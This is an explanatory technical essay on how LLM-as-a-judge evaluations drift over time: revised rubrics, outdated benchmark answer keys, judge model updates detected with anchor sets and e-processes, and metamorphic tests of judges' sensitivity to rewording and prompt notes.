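A judge may keep its verdict even when its criterion is edited. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of medical criteria, but a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Newer judges seem to follow their criteria much more closely. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 5.5 models to grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. The same judge passed anywhere from 2% to 100% of the same correct reports, depending on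 what the rubric asked for.

The change is hardest to notice when the criterion is vague. The manager would agree with "the reply tells the customer everything they need to know" both before and after deciding about the receipt. Nobody edits the criterion, so there is no edit date to show when the standard changed, and the judge may or may not start to expect a receipt. The "both are bad" button on Chatbot Arena is a similarly vague criterion, applied by people. Its label stayed the same while votes on unchanged models became harsher.

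A vague criterion can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated, so making every criterion precise is not a good solution. One of the rubrics that Asgari and colleagues tested included a check that the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. This check caught all 12 omissions that the rubric's author had not planned for. Claude Opus 5.5 then revised the rubric over four rounds to remove ambiguity and fill gaps. It deleted the check in nearly every environment, once calling it "the vague completeness check". The revised rubrics caught only three of the 12 omissions in one run and one in another.

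### A better standard or an easier one

The two EvalGen users who changed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that a useful list can include other things. They may also have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5-Turbo could manage. Either way, the pass rate rises without any output improving. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior", but the study cannot separate the two motives. Szymanski and colleagues also saw criteria converge on features of the outputs that people had just read, and warn that criteria written by LLMs in this way may overfit to flawed responses.

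People can also reword instructions on purpose until they get the result they want. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) showed how this can happen when researchers use an LLM to label data. In one test, models labelled peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so almost any "AI" label is a mistake, but some prompts and settings produced enough of these mistakes to suggest a real finding. In 73.9% of these cases, the same prompt and settings did not produce the false finding on the next model released. They therefore propose that researchers commit to a procedure before the model they will run it on exists.

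A team that has revised its criteria could similarly test them on the next version of its system. If the team had fitted the criteria to quirks in one batch of outputs, the higher pass rate would probably not carry over. But criteria that are too lenient would pass the next version as well.

To tell whether new criteria are better or just easier to meet, a team first has to keep every version, with its date, the reason for the change and the outputs that prompted it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes RULERS, a system that stores criteria in numbered bundles that nobody can alter. The team can then regrade its old outputs under the new criteria, using the same judge model throughout. The pass rates below are invented.

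| | Criteria, version 1 | Criteria, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old system's outputs | 60% | 74% |
| New system's outputs | 64% | 78% |

If a team compared only the first and last scores, it would report a rise from 60% to 78%. Regrading shows that 4 points of that rise came from changes to the system and 14 from changes to the criteria.

Because this comparison can't show whether version 2 is right, the team also needs a held-out set of outputs that people have graded without knowing which system wrote them, and that nobody consults while revising the criteria. If version 2 agrees with those grades better than version 1 did, the revision was probably an improvement. Version 2 is probably just easier to pass if it passes more of the outputs that people failed. The agreement scores that EvalGen shows its users can't replace the held-out set, because they are calculated from the same grades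 that were used to select the checks.

Models are a poor substitute for people in revising evaluation criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of rubrics on which five LLM judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but not detectably more with human experts. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Asgari and colleagues had a model write test reports to check a rubric it had written. The judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72 tests, yet the judge passed only 5.6% of correct reports when using that rubric. The model had put the same unnecessary requirements into the tests and the rubric.

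The standards of the people who grade the held-out set can drift too, so they should regrade part of it each time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. An AI system chose the second set of ideas to suit the scientists' first ratings, and these scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale. But the scientists also rated one idea, which appeared unchanged in both rounds, 0.44 points higher the second time. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each scientist's change on that idea, the gain disappeared. Both changes were small enough to be chance, but if the standard moved in this study, it became more lenient.

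The main objection to fixed criteria is that they preserve early mistakes. One EvalGen user twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. The rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports is a more serious example, because a team that froze it would have kept rejecting nearly all good work. After one revision based on 36 labelled reports, the rubric passed more than 80% of correct ones and still caught every flaw it had caught before.

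Asgari and colleagues instead review each proposed change, as programmers review changes to code. Their best procedure blocks a new check if it fails a correct report, and keeps an old check if it is the only one that catches some flaw. It also protects checks that came from people or from labelled examples. In nine of ten series of automated revisions, this kept the rubric within five points of its starting quality. The labelled examples have to be varied. A simpler procedure, which looked only at overall results in four simulated systems, accepted a revision that changed no verdicts in those four. In eight other systems, the same revision cut the share of correct reports passed from 96% to 71%. Protecting human-written checks also preserves any mistakes in them until a person corrects them.

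A team can keep its criteria fixed during a comparison and revise them before the next one. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results under both a fixed standard and a current one, because users may need more than they used to. The shop would then publish two figures, the share of replies that meet the original criteria and the share that also mention the receipt.

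## Outdated answer keys and updated judge models

Graders can become less accurate over time even if a team never edits them. A stored answer goes out of date when the facts change, and an LLM judge may score differently after its provider updates the model.

### Stored answers that have expired

SelfAware, a 2023 question set, includes a question about which country is the world's most populous. The stored answer is China, so a model that correctly answers "India" fails. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common outdated answers are in five widely used sets of factual questions.

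An LLM picked out the time-sensitive questions, those whose answers can change. Software then looked up each current answer on Wikipedia, or through a series of web searches if Wikipedia had too little. Jiang and colleagues counted how often the current answer differed from the answer key. They also asked eight models the questions and counted the replies that matched the current answer but not the key.

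| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive questions with an outdated answer, July 2025 | Time-sensitive questions where the key failed an up-to-date reply (range over eight models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

The figures of 24% to 64% are shares of each benchmark's time-sensitive questions, not of all its questions. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions were time-sensitive and 24% of those had outdated answers, 2.4% of the whole benchmark would be outdated.

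The figures are also rough. When people checked a sample of the retrieved answers, 89.5% correctly reflected the search results, and many of the errors would be counted as outdated answers in the key. BoolQ's 64% is especially hard to accept because its questions are yes-or-no, so a coin toss would match the key about half the time.

BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and if the task is to answer from that passage, the old answer is still correct. Without the passage, the answers of the model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the key. With the passage in the prompt, they agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts, presumably because many passages are as old as the key.

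Outdated answer keys lower some models' scores more than others'. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini lost credit for up-to-date replies on 24% of the time-sensitive questions, compared with only 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. A team that switched to the model with more current knowledge would measure less improvement than it had gained. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are affected more, but their data don't clearly support this, because GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five sets even though four of the other models are newer.

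### A falling score with two possible causes

Suppose the shop uses an LLM judge to score every chatbot reply out of 100, and the average falls from 80 to 74. The replies may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter, and the shop cannot tell which from the score alone. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". If the provider updated the judge without notice, the shop may not even realise that the judge could be the cause.

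*Who Drifted* separates changes in the judge from changes in the outputs it scores by using an anchor set, a fixed collection of old outputs that people have already scored. The current judge keeps rescoring these anchors alongside the new outputs. Since neither the anchors nor their human scores change, a lasting change in the judge's average score on the anchors must come from the judge.

Suppose people gave the shop's anchors an average score of 70 and the judge originally gave them 72. The table shows three things that could happen next.

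| | Judge's average on new replies | Judge's average on anchors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 72 | |
| New replies fall, anchors stay | 74 | 72 | Replies are about 6 points worse |
| Both fall | 74 | 66 | Judge is about 6 points stricter |
| New replies stay, anchors rise | 80 | 78 | Judge is about 6 points more lenient, and replies are about 6 points worse |

The case in the last row is easy to miss without anchors, because a more lenient judge hides a real decline. If both averages fall, the judge goes from scoring 2 points above the human scores to 4 points below them, so the shop shouldn't assume that the updated judge is better.

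If scores fall only on the new replies, the anchors rule out the judge as the cause, but they can't show whether the chatbot got worse or customers started asking harder questions. The subtraction in the table also assumes that the judge's scoring shifted by the same amount on the anchors and the new replies.

### Betting that the judge has changed

Real averages fluctuate, so the shop needs a test to tell a lasting change from noise. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the shop runs it once. If the shop reruns it after every new score, a false alarm becomes likely over a long period.

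*Who Drifted* instead uses an e-process, a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The odds are set so that the bettor cannot expect to gain if the claim is true. A large gain is therefore evidence of a change.

The bet is on the gap between the judge's score and the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The method rescales this gap so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

*g* = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

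The baseline, *q*, is the average of *g* over the whole anchor set at the start. The judge doesn't have to agree with people, because any constant difference is already part of *q*. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor each time the judge rescores an anchor:

factor = 1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*)

Here *λ* is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier scores. The stake grows if the judge has become stricter. A second bet, which uses *g* − *q* instead of *q* − *g*, grows if the judge has become more lenient.

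As long as the judge has not changed, each factor averages 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues and however often somebody looks. With two bets, one in each direction, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. Keeping that limit with more criteria requires a higher alarm level. Five criteria have ten bets, so they need a level of 100.

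For example, suppose *q* is 0.5 and *λ* is 1. If the judge hasn't changed, *g* might be 0.4 for one anchor and 0.6 for the next. The factors are 1.1 and 0.9, and together they turn a stake of 1 into 0.99. If the judge starts scoring everything 0.2 lower, *g* settles around 0.4 and each factor is about 1.1. The stake passes 20 after 32 anchors, which takes 160 new replies if the judge rescores one anchor for every five. Noise in the scores can delay this.

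### How well the anchors worked

The experiments in *Who Drifted* used two datasets that people had already rated, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change occurred at item 300. The original judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and scored most criteria 0.02 to 0.07 higher. In the other, the same model ran with a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23.

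The table compares the e-process with two older methods on the same anchor scores. One reruns a standard z-test on a moving window of recent scores, which *Who Drifted* describes as the industry default. The other is Page–Hinkley, a classical method for detecting changes, with an alarm level set using extra runs in which nothing changed. Each cell gives the result for replies, then for summaries.

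| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The e-process needs a lot of data to detect a small change. These results used 200 anchors, with one rescored for every five new items, and the e-process needed a median of about 500 items to detect the lenient judge. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the judge in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

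The team also needs to know whether the judge or the product caused a drop in scores. A separate monitor detects falling scores on new items, but a stricter judge can trigger it too. If that alarm comes before the anchors have provided enough evidence, the drop is wrongly attributed to the product. The method therefore waits for a set number of items and attributes the drop to the judge if the anchor alarm comes in that time. With the stricter judge on the first dataset, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs when it waited 50 items, and in 10 when it waited 300. On summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the longer wait reduced these errors from 5 of 120 runs to none.

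In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but the method still flags only the judge. The rationale is that the product's alarm can't be trusted until the judge has been recalibrated. But a team that stops investigating once the judge is flagged would miss a real decline in the product.

Anchors can go out of date as well. When the shop extends its return window to 45 days, an old reply that says "30 days" still has a high human score. A judge with the new policy in its prompt will correctly mark it down, which will make the judge look stricter on the anchor test. The same happens if people's standards have changed. The remedy is to have people rescore the anchors whenever the specification changes.

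A fixed set also can't show how the judge handles new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge agrees less with people as the cases change. Having people grade fresh outputs can catch this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service whose human raters score about 300 recent outputs a week, with extra weight on newer catalogue items. The judge passes if it stays within a range based on how much the raters disagree with one another, so a difficult week doesn't count against it. It passed every week of a large trial, but the raters still noticed kinds of failure that called for changes to the rubrics.

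### Updates that change more than the average

*Who Drifted* looks for a change in the average gap on each criterion. This suits an update that makes a judge slightly stricter or more lenient on everything, but some updates change a judge in other ways.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of successive judge models on the same machine-learning research proposals. The models' weights are public, so Zhang and Yang could run exact copies of both versions. The table shows how much of the top 30% of proposals changed and how far the average score moved in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary.

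| Update | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Excess over rerunning the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | no clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because even an unchanged judge can give different scores when it grades the same proposals again. By that measure, the Gemma update was the most disruptive, though it had no clear effect on the average score. The new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and these changes largely cancelled out, so a test of the average could easily miss such an update.

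The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, so somebody reading its explanations might not have noticed the repeated score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not occur when the model reviewed code. A team therefore has to test a new judge on the kind of material they will use it to score.

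Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a team switches to a new version of its judge model. If more than half the scores are identical, or the new version barely separates good items from bad ones, the team should not use that version. If the ranking of items has changed by more than the usual noise, the team should regrade its items or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, a correction fitted on the anchors may be enough.

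They tried the check on OpenAI's move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. It correctly indicated that the new judge was stricter but could still tell good proposals from bad. On a larger set, the two versions placed 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of a cut-off, and the correction reduced this to 19%. So many verdicts can still differ after a correction that the check recommends.

Some updates matter less. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring releases of the MiniMax M2 series on four sets of human judgments and found no reliable difference in accuracy. On the three sets that compare pairs of answers, accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. But two equally accurate judges can make mistakes on different items, so a particular system's score may still change when the judge is updated.

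### Rewriting the specification on purpose

Sometimes the owners of a specification change it, and the grader has to follow the new version. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SpecBench, a benchmark of 1,500 requests in five areas, such as children's stories and secure programming. Each area has about 20 rules. GPT-4.1 judges each answer, marking every rule as followed, broken or not applicable. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other answer gets 30%, plus up to 70% depending on the share of applicable behaviour rules it follows.

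For the experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote new rules for all five areas and evaluated 12 models again. Some rules changed a great deal. The old story rules required an ending in which things don't turn out as hoped, while the new ones require a surprising "win-win resolution". The old programming rules required a comment for every variable, and the new ones require comments on whole blocks of code.

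The scores changed, but the rankings hardly did. On the combined score, the rank correlation between the old and new results (Kendall's tau) was 0.97, which corresponds to one of the 66 pairs of models switching order. It was 0.94 on safety alone (two pairs) and 0.85 on behaviour alone (five pairs).

The experiment shows that a judge can need little editing. The team replaced the text of the rules and kept the same requests and judge.

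The stable ranking is weaker evidence that the judge applied the new rules correctly. SpecBench includes the rules in each model's prompt, so the models presumably wrote new answers to suit them. The experiment therefore tests both how well the models follow new rules and how the judge grades their answers. A judge that ignored the rules and rewarded generally good answers could also have produced a stable ranking, since the better models would probably have stayed ahead. To rule this out, people would have to grade answers under the new rules. Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4.1 against human annotators on 1,200 answers and found close agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.86), but they report no separate check for the rewritten rules.

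A stable ranking is also of limited use to the shop, which has one chatbot and wants to know how many of its replies are right. If the judge became too lenient under the new policy, that count would be too high, even if the judge still ranked a dozen chatbots perfectly.

### Where the errors appear

An outdated assertion tends to produce the same error every time. Anyone who reads a few of the "45 days" replies that the shop's old check rejected can see what is wrong. Correcting the number and rerunning the check fixes all the verdicts. Wrong passes are harder to notice because people seldom review replies that passed.

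When a judge drifts, there may be no single verdict that reveals the change. After the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in *Who Drifted*, no average score on the assistant replies moved by more than about 0.07, but the two models gave identical scores on only 63% to 83% of the replies, depending on the criterion. Someone comparing a few old and new verdicts would see some scores rise and others fall, much as they might with an unchanged judge, and would need to compare many items to see the overall shift.

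If a judge becomes stricter by the same amount on everything, the shop can no longer compare this month's average with last month's, but it can still compare two chatbots that the judge scored this week. An outdated answer can distort both comparisons, as it did for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. A judge update that reorders items, as Gemma's did, can also distort both.

### Keeping the old judge

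Teams can guard against judge drift by pinning the judge, which means requesting one specific version of the model instead of the latest. This prevents most unannounced changes. However, Zhang and Yang caution that a pinned version of an online model does not guarantee fixed weights, unlike a copy the team runs itself.

Pinning also works only while the provider offers that version. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 message from OpenAI to its customers, lists several dated model versions that would shut down on July 23, 2026. One was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o for web search, so a team that pinned it could have used it for about 16 months. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement prevents researchers from using a model in continuing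 or comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models available again, but a team that needs a retired judge now still can't use it.

A team can avoid this by keeping its own copy of a judge with public weights. The copy will not change, but unless its prompt includes a current reference, it may judge less accurately as the facts it learned in training go out of date.

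If the judge is going to be retired, the team should run the old and new versions on the anchors and on a sample of current outputs while both are available. After the old judge is retired, the team can't find out how it would have scored new outputs, although the new judge can still score old ones.

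## Rewording the same answer in front of a judge

An LLM judge can also change its verdict simply because an answer is worded differently, even when the judge model, the criterion and the facts stay the same. To test for this, a tester changes the wording or layout of an answer without changing its merit, has the judge grade both versions and compares the verdicts.

### Tests that need no answer key

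Rewording an answer to see whether a judge's verdict changes is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks that related inputs receive suitably related outputs. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 report on software testing. The method is useful when nobody knows the correct output. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same result for 20° and 160°, and a tester can check this without knowing either sine.

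The verdict should stay the same in some tests and change in others. Here is one of each for the shop, whose return window is now 45 days. The criterion is "states the return window correctly".

| Original reply | Changed reply | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 45 days to return it." | "We accept returns for 45 days." | stay the same |
| "You have 45 days to return it." | "You have 30 days to return it." | change from pass to fail |

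If the judge passes one reply in the first row and fails the other, one of those verdicts must be wrong. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) uses this to put a lower bound on a judge's error rate without human labels. If the verdicts differ on 10% of such pairs, at least 5% of all verdicts are wrong. The true figure may be higher, because a judge can also be wrong about both versions. The second row is needed because a judge that passed everything would never change its verdict after a rewording.

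When a judge gives scores, the test compares them. In an example from Ludwick and Hsiao, a judge scores the toxicity of a text about a neighbourhood energy programme, and of the same text with an added remark that likens a residents' association to a daycare room. The second score should be at least as high as the first, minus a small allowance for noise.

### How much a judge varies on identical input

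The allowance is necessary because a judge may give different verdicts on identical input. Developers try to prevent this by pinning the judge and setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested whether that works. Four judges compared stored answers from ten models with a reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed on two sets of user requests.

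| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The disagreements came from a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of them. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which gives the average of about 5% across all comparisons. Many of these comparisons were probably close calls. The cause may be small rounding differences that arise when a server processes many requests together, but Ayyagari did not test this.

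Most of this variation averages out over a whole benchmark. Gemini's top five models were the same in every run, but Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

Variation also depends on the kind of verdict, since a finer scale leaves more room for small changes. When Han and Kim had their five judges repeat their verdicts, two runs of GPT-6 Luna differed on 8.6% of yes-or-no verdicts about medical replies and on 24.6% of 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries.

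A tester who ignores this variation will blame the wording for too much. Suppose a judge gives different verdicts on 7% of reworded replies. If it also gives different verdicts on 5% of identical replies, the rewording accounts for only about 2 points:

cost of rewording = agreement on identical input − agreement across wordings

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) use this subtraction in *JudgeSense* but point out that it can mislead. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with itself half the time on identical input and half the time after a rewording. The difference would be zero, so this random judge would look perfectly robust. They therefore draw no conclusion about a judge on any task where it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

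### Paraphrase, layout and typing errors

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a tool that generates such tests automatically. They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, using three benchmarks of written answers. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, and Persuade consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6.

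A model paraphrased each answer, lengthened it, shortened it, or rewrote it so that the correct verdict was reversed. Three further tests changed only blank lines, spaces or indentation. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected verdict.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical input) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
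| Layout (range over three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter | 73% | not tested | 48% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes affect LLM judges more than paraphrase does, and suggest that typing errors would too. The first claim is doubtful. They did not test the second, because none of their changes introduced a typing error.

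Only HarmBench supports the claim about formatting. On FORTRESS, paraphrase instead caused far more mismatches than layout. On Persuade, the judges matched the expected score on only 38% of the unchanged essays, so the similar figures for layout don't show that layout had any effect. The 60% for paraphrased essays would imply that paraphrasing makes an essay easier to score correctly, which is also implausible. With about ten items per test, the samples are too small to settle the matter. On HarmBench, one layout test gave 40% for one judge and 93% for another.

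The scoring also does not separate wrong verdicts from inconsistent ones. It counts matches with an expected verdict, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdict before and after a change loses points for inconsistency.

Dev and colleagues used a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, to test whether judges notice changes that should alter their verdict. They edited 16 records of agents at work so that each one broke the grading rules. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet on this benchmark, caught 11, and the other three judges caught 14 each. In the reverse test, with records edited to follow the rules, Opus was right on 15 and Gemini on 12. More expensive judges were not more reliable in these tests. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the cheapest of the four and had the highest average on both FORTRESS and HarmBench.

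### Tests made for one particular judge

A change that is irrelevant to one criterion may matter to another. Removing the blank lines between paragraphs should not affect whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it could reasonably lower a score for professionalism. Adding a relevant detail should lower a score for brevity and may raise one for completeness. A fixed list of tests, like the one Dev and colleagues use, can therefore count a judge's correct score as an error.

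SANE, the system that Ludwick and Hsiao built, gives an AI agent a judge's description, code and some sample inputs. The agent works out what the judge should detect, then designs changes and states how each should affect the score. Three runs of another model, GPT-5.2, vote on whether each test is sound. They check that the test suits the criterion, that the new text makes the intended change, and that the expected effect applies to that text.

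Ludwick and Hsiao compared this with the fixed list, using the same model to write both sets of tests for five judges.

| | SANE | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of tests proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Groups that passed validation | 77 (58%) | 21 (60%) |
| Groups that found a fault in the judge | 31 | 10 |
| Judges with at least one fault found | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

SANE's advantage is coverage. Validated groups from the fixed list found a fault more often than SANE's did (48% against 40%), but the list found none in the judges of toxicity and professionalism. SANE's tests also ranked 11 models as judges of faithfulness in a similar order to human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the fixed list.

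Around 40% of the proposed groups failed validation under both methods. A team that skipped this step would blame its judge for many faults that were in the tests. The validation is done by a model, which may also make mistakes. Each judge graded each text only once, so some of the recorded faults may be ordinary variation that exceeded the allowance.

### Notes that tell the judge what to think

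The text around an answer can also affect a verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave judges pairs of programs or unit tests, one correct and one not, and asked which was better. They then added notes to the judge's prompt without changing either candidate. In one note, they described the first candidate as having a "confident, constructive tone" and the second as hesitant. In others, they wrote that 90% of developers preferred the first, or that it was a refined version of the second.

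With the note about tone, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy in judging code generation rose from 61% to 93% when the correct program came first and fell from 44% to 8% when it came second. The judge therefore chose the first program more often with the note, whichever program was correct.

| Judge | Note about tone | Chose the first program when it was correct | Chose the first program when it was wrong | Difference |
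|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | no | 61.0% | 55.7% | 5.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | yes | 92.6% | 91.6% | 1.0 point |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 67.5% | 24.6% | 42.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 76.4% | 33.2% | 43.2 points |

The last column is Youden's J in percentage points. Qwen2.5-Coder could barely distinguish correct programs from wrong ones even without the note, which may be why the note changed its judgments so easily. Qwen3-4B was a much better judge. The note made it choose the first program about 9 points more often, whether or not that program was correct, but didn't change its ability to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

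A tester who always put the correct program first would have concluded that the note made Qwen3-4B more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested their GPT judge in only that order, to save money, so its gains under some notes may only reflect a stronger preference for the first answer. Its losses show that a stronger judge is also sensitive to the notes. When a note said that the first answer had "rich formatting and engaging trivia", the judge's accuracy at picking the correct unit test fell from 77.5% to 61.0%.

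Some of these notes would be real evidence if they were true, so they are not pure rewordings. A person who heard that 90% of developers preferred one program might reasonably lean towards it in a close case. The notes would not affect a grader that ran the programs, which is how the benchmark's designers decided which ones were correct.

### Rewording the criterion

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested how much the wording of a criterion matters, using 25 judges and 880 items. For example, judges had to decide whether a statement was "factually correct" under one wording and whether it was "accurate" under another. Each judge graded every item twice under each of two wordings, and these grades provide both agreement figures in the subtraction.

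Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was about 18 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and about 6 points or less on the other three, where they chose between two options. The longer scale only partly explains the difference, because coherence still had the largest loss after the ratings were reduced to two levels. People may also disagree more about what "coherent" means than about whether a statement is accurate. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones from the same family.

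The numbering of a rubric's levels can affect a judge's scores, as can the wording. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering but kept the descriptions, so the description of the best work could move from 5 to 1. Once converted back to the original scale, the scores should have been the same. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the original and converted scores never agreed more closely than the judge agreed with itself on a repeat run, and every judge was affected to some degree.

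Rewording an instruction can easily change its meaning by accident. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because one wording of an instruction reversed what "yes" and "no" meant, so judges that answered both wordings correctly looked inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge? (2026)* reports that a second wording changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 runs. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the changes may not be due to wording alone.

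Negative criteria can lead a judge to return the opposite of the verdict it reasoned to. One of the medical criteria that Han and Kim used passes a reply only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a trial case, the user asked which desk to go to, and the reply only asked questions back. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that the reply should fail, then returned the value for a pass. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* found the same kind of reversal in customer-support conversations. Judges handled positive requirements about equally well in Korean and English, but negative ones caused far more errors in Korean. It is therefore better to state requirements positively where possible. For example, the shop could write "leaves the refund date open" instead of "does not promise a refund date".

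Rewording can change individual verdicts without making a judge less accurate overall. When Han and Kim had a model rewrite whole rubrics without adding requirements, the panel's agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. Average agreement stays about the same if about as many verdicts become right as become wrong. This may not matter to a shop that wants an overall pass rate, but it would matter to a customer whose complaint depends on one verdict.

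A judge that ignored its criterion would be perfectly stable under rewording, so a tester also has to reverse the criterion and check that the verdict changes. The small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested failed this check on most answers.

### How often a verdict on one criterion is right

Stability does not show which verdicts are correct. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on 3,486 verdicts, each about whether one response met one criterion. Four judge models first graded whole lists of criteria, and Pan and colleagues dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then graded the remaining criteria one at a time. Cases on which they now agreed went into the easy set. Cases they still disputed went to two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and entered the hard set if those two agreed.

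GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard set. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good outputs a judge passes and the share of bad outputs it fails, so 50% is no better than chance. o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 85%, but it had helped to set the correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not, scored 83%. All these figures understate how well judges do on ordinary criteria, because even the easy set leaves out criteria that caused no dispute at first. The answer key is also imperfect, since people agreed with it on only 85% of a sample.

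The other criteria in the prompt also affect a verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 82% when it judged one criterion per request and 70% when it judged the whole list at once, with written reasoning in both cases. Separate requests take more compute because the judge has to reread the response for each criterion. Written reasoning raised accuracy by about 7 to 9 points, whereas the verifiers of mathematical answers did well without it. All four judges did slightly worse on criteria about format structure than on criteria about form in general, which also cover quantities and order. Pan and colleagues suggest checking format structure with code instead.

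Fixing how a judge interprets its criteria may also help. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that RULERS, which stores criteria in unalterable bundles, gave more stable scores than other methods when the rubric was reworded or its criteria reordered.

### What rewording does to an assertion

An assertion always gives the same result on identical input, so one run shows how it treats a particular wording. The shop's assertion, updated to search for "45 days", passes "45 DAYS" because it ignores capitals. It fails "forty-five days" and, perhaps unexpectedly, "a 45-day return window". Whether a rewording changes the result depends entirely on what the parser removes or recognises, as with equivalent mathematical answers.

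A programmer can also rename every variable in an assertion without changing any verdicts, but replacing one word in a judge's criterion may change some.

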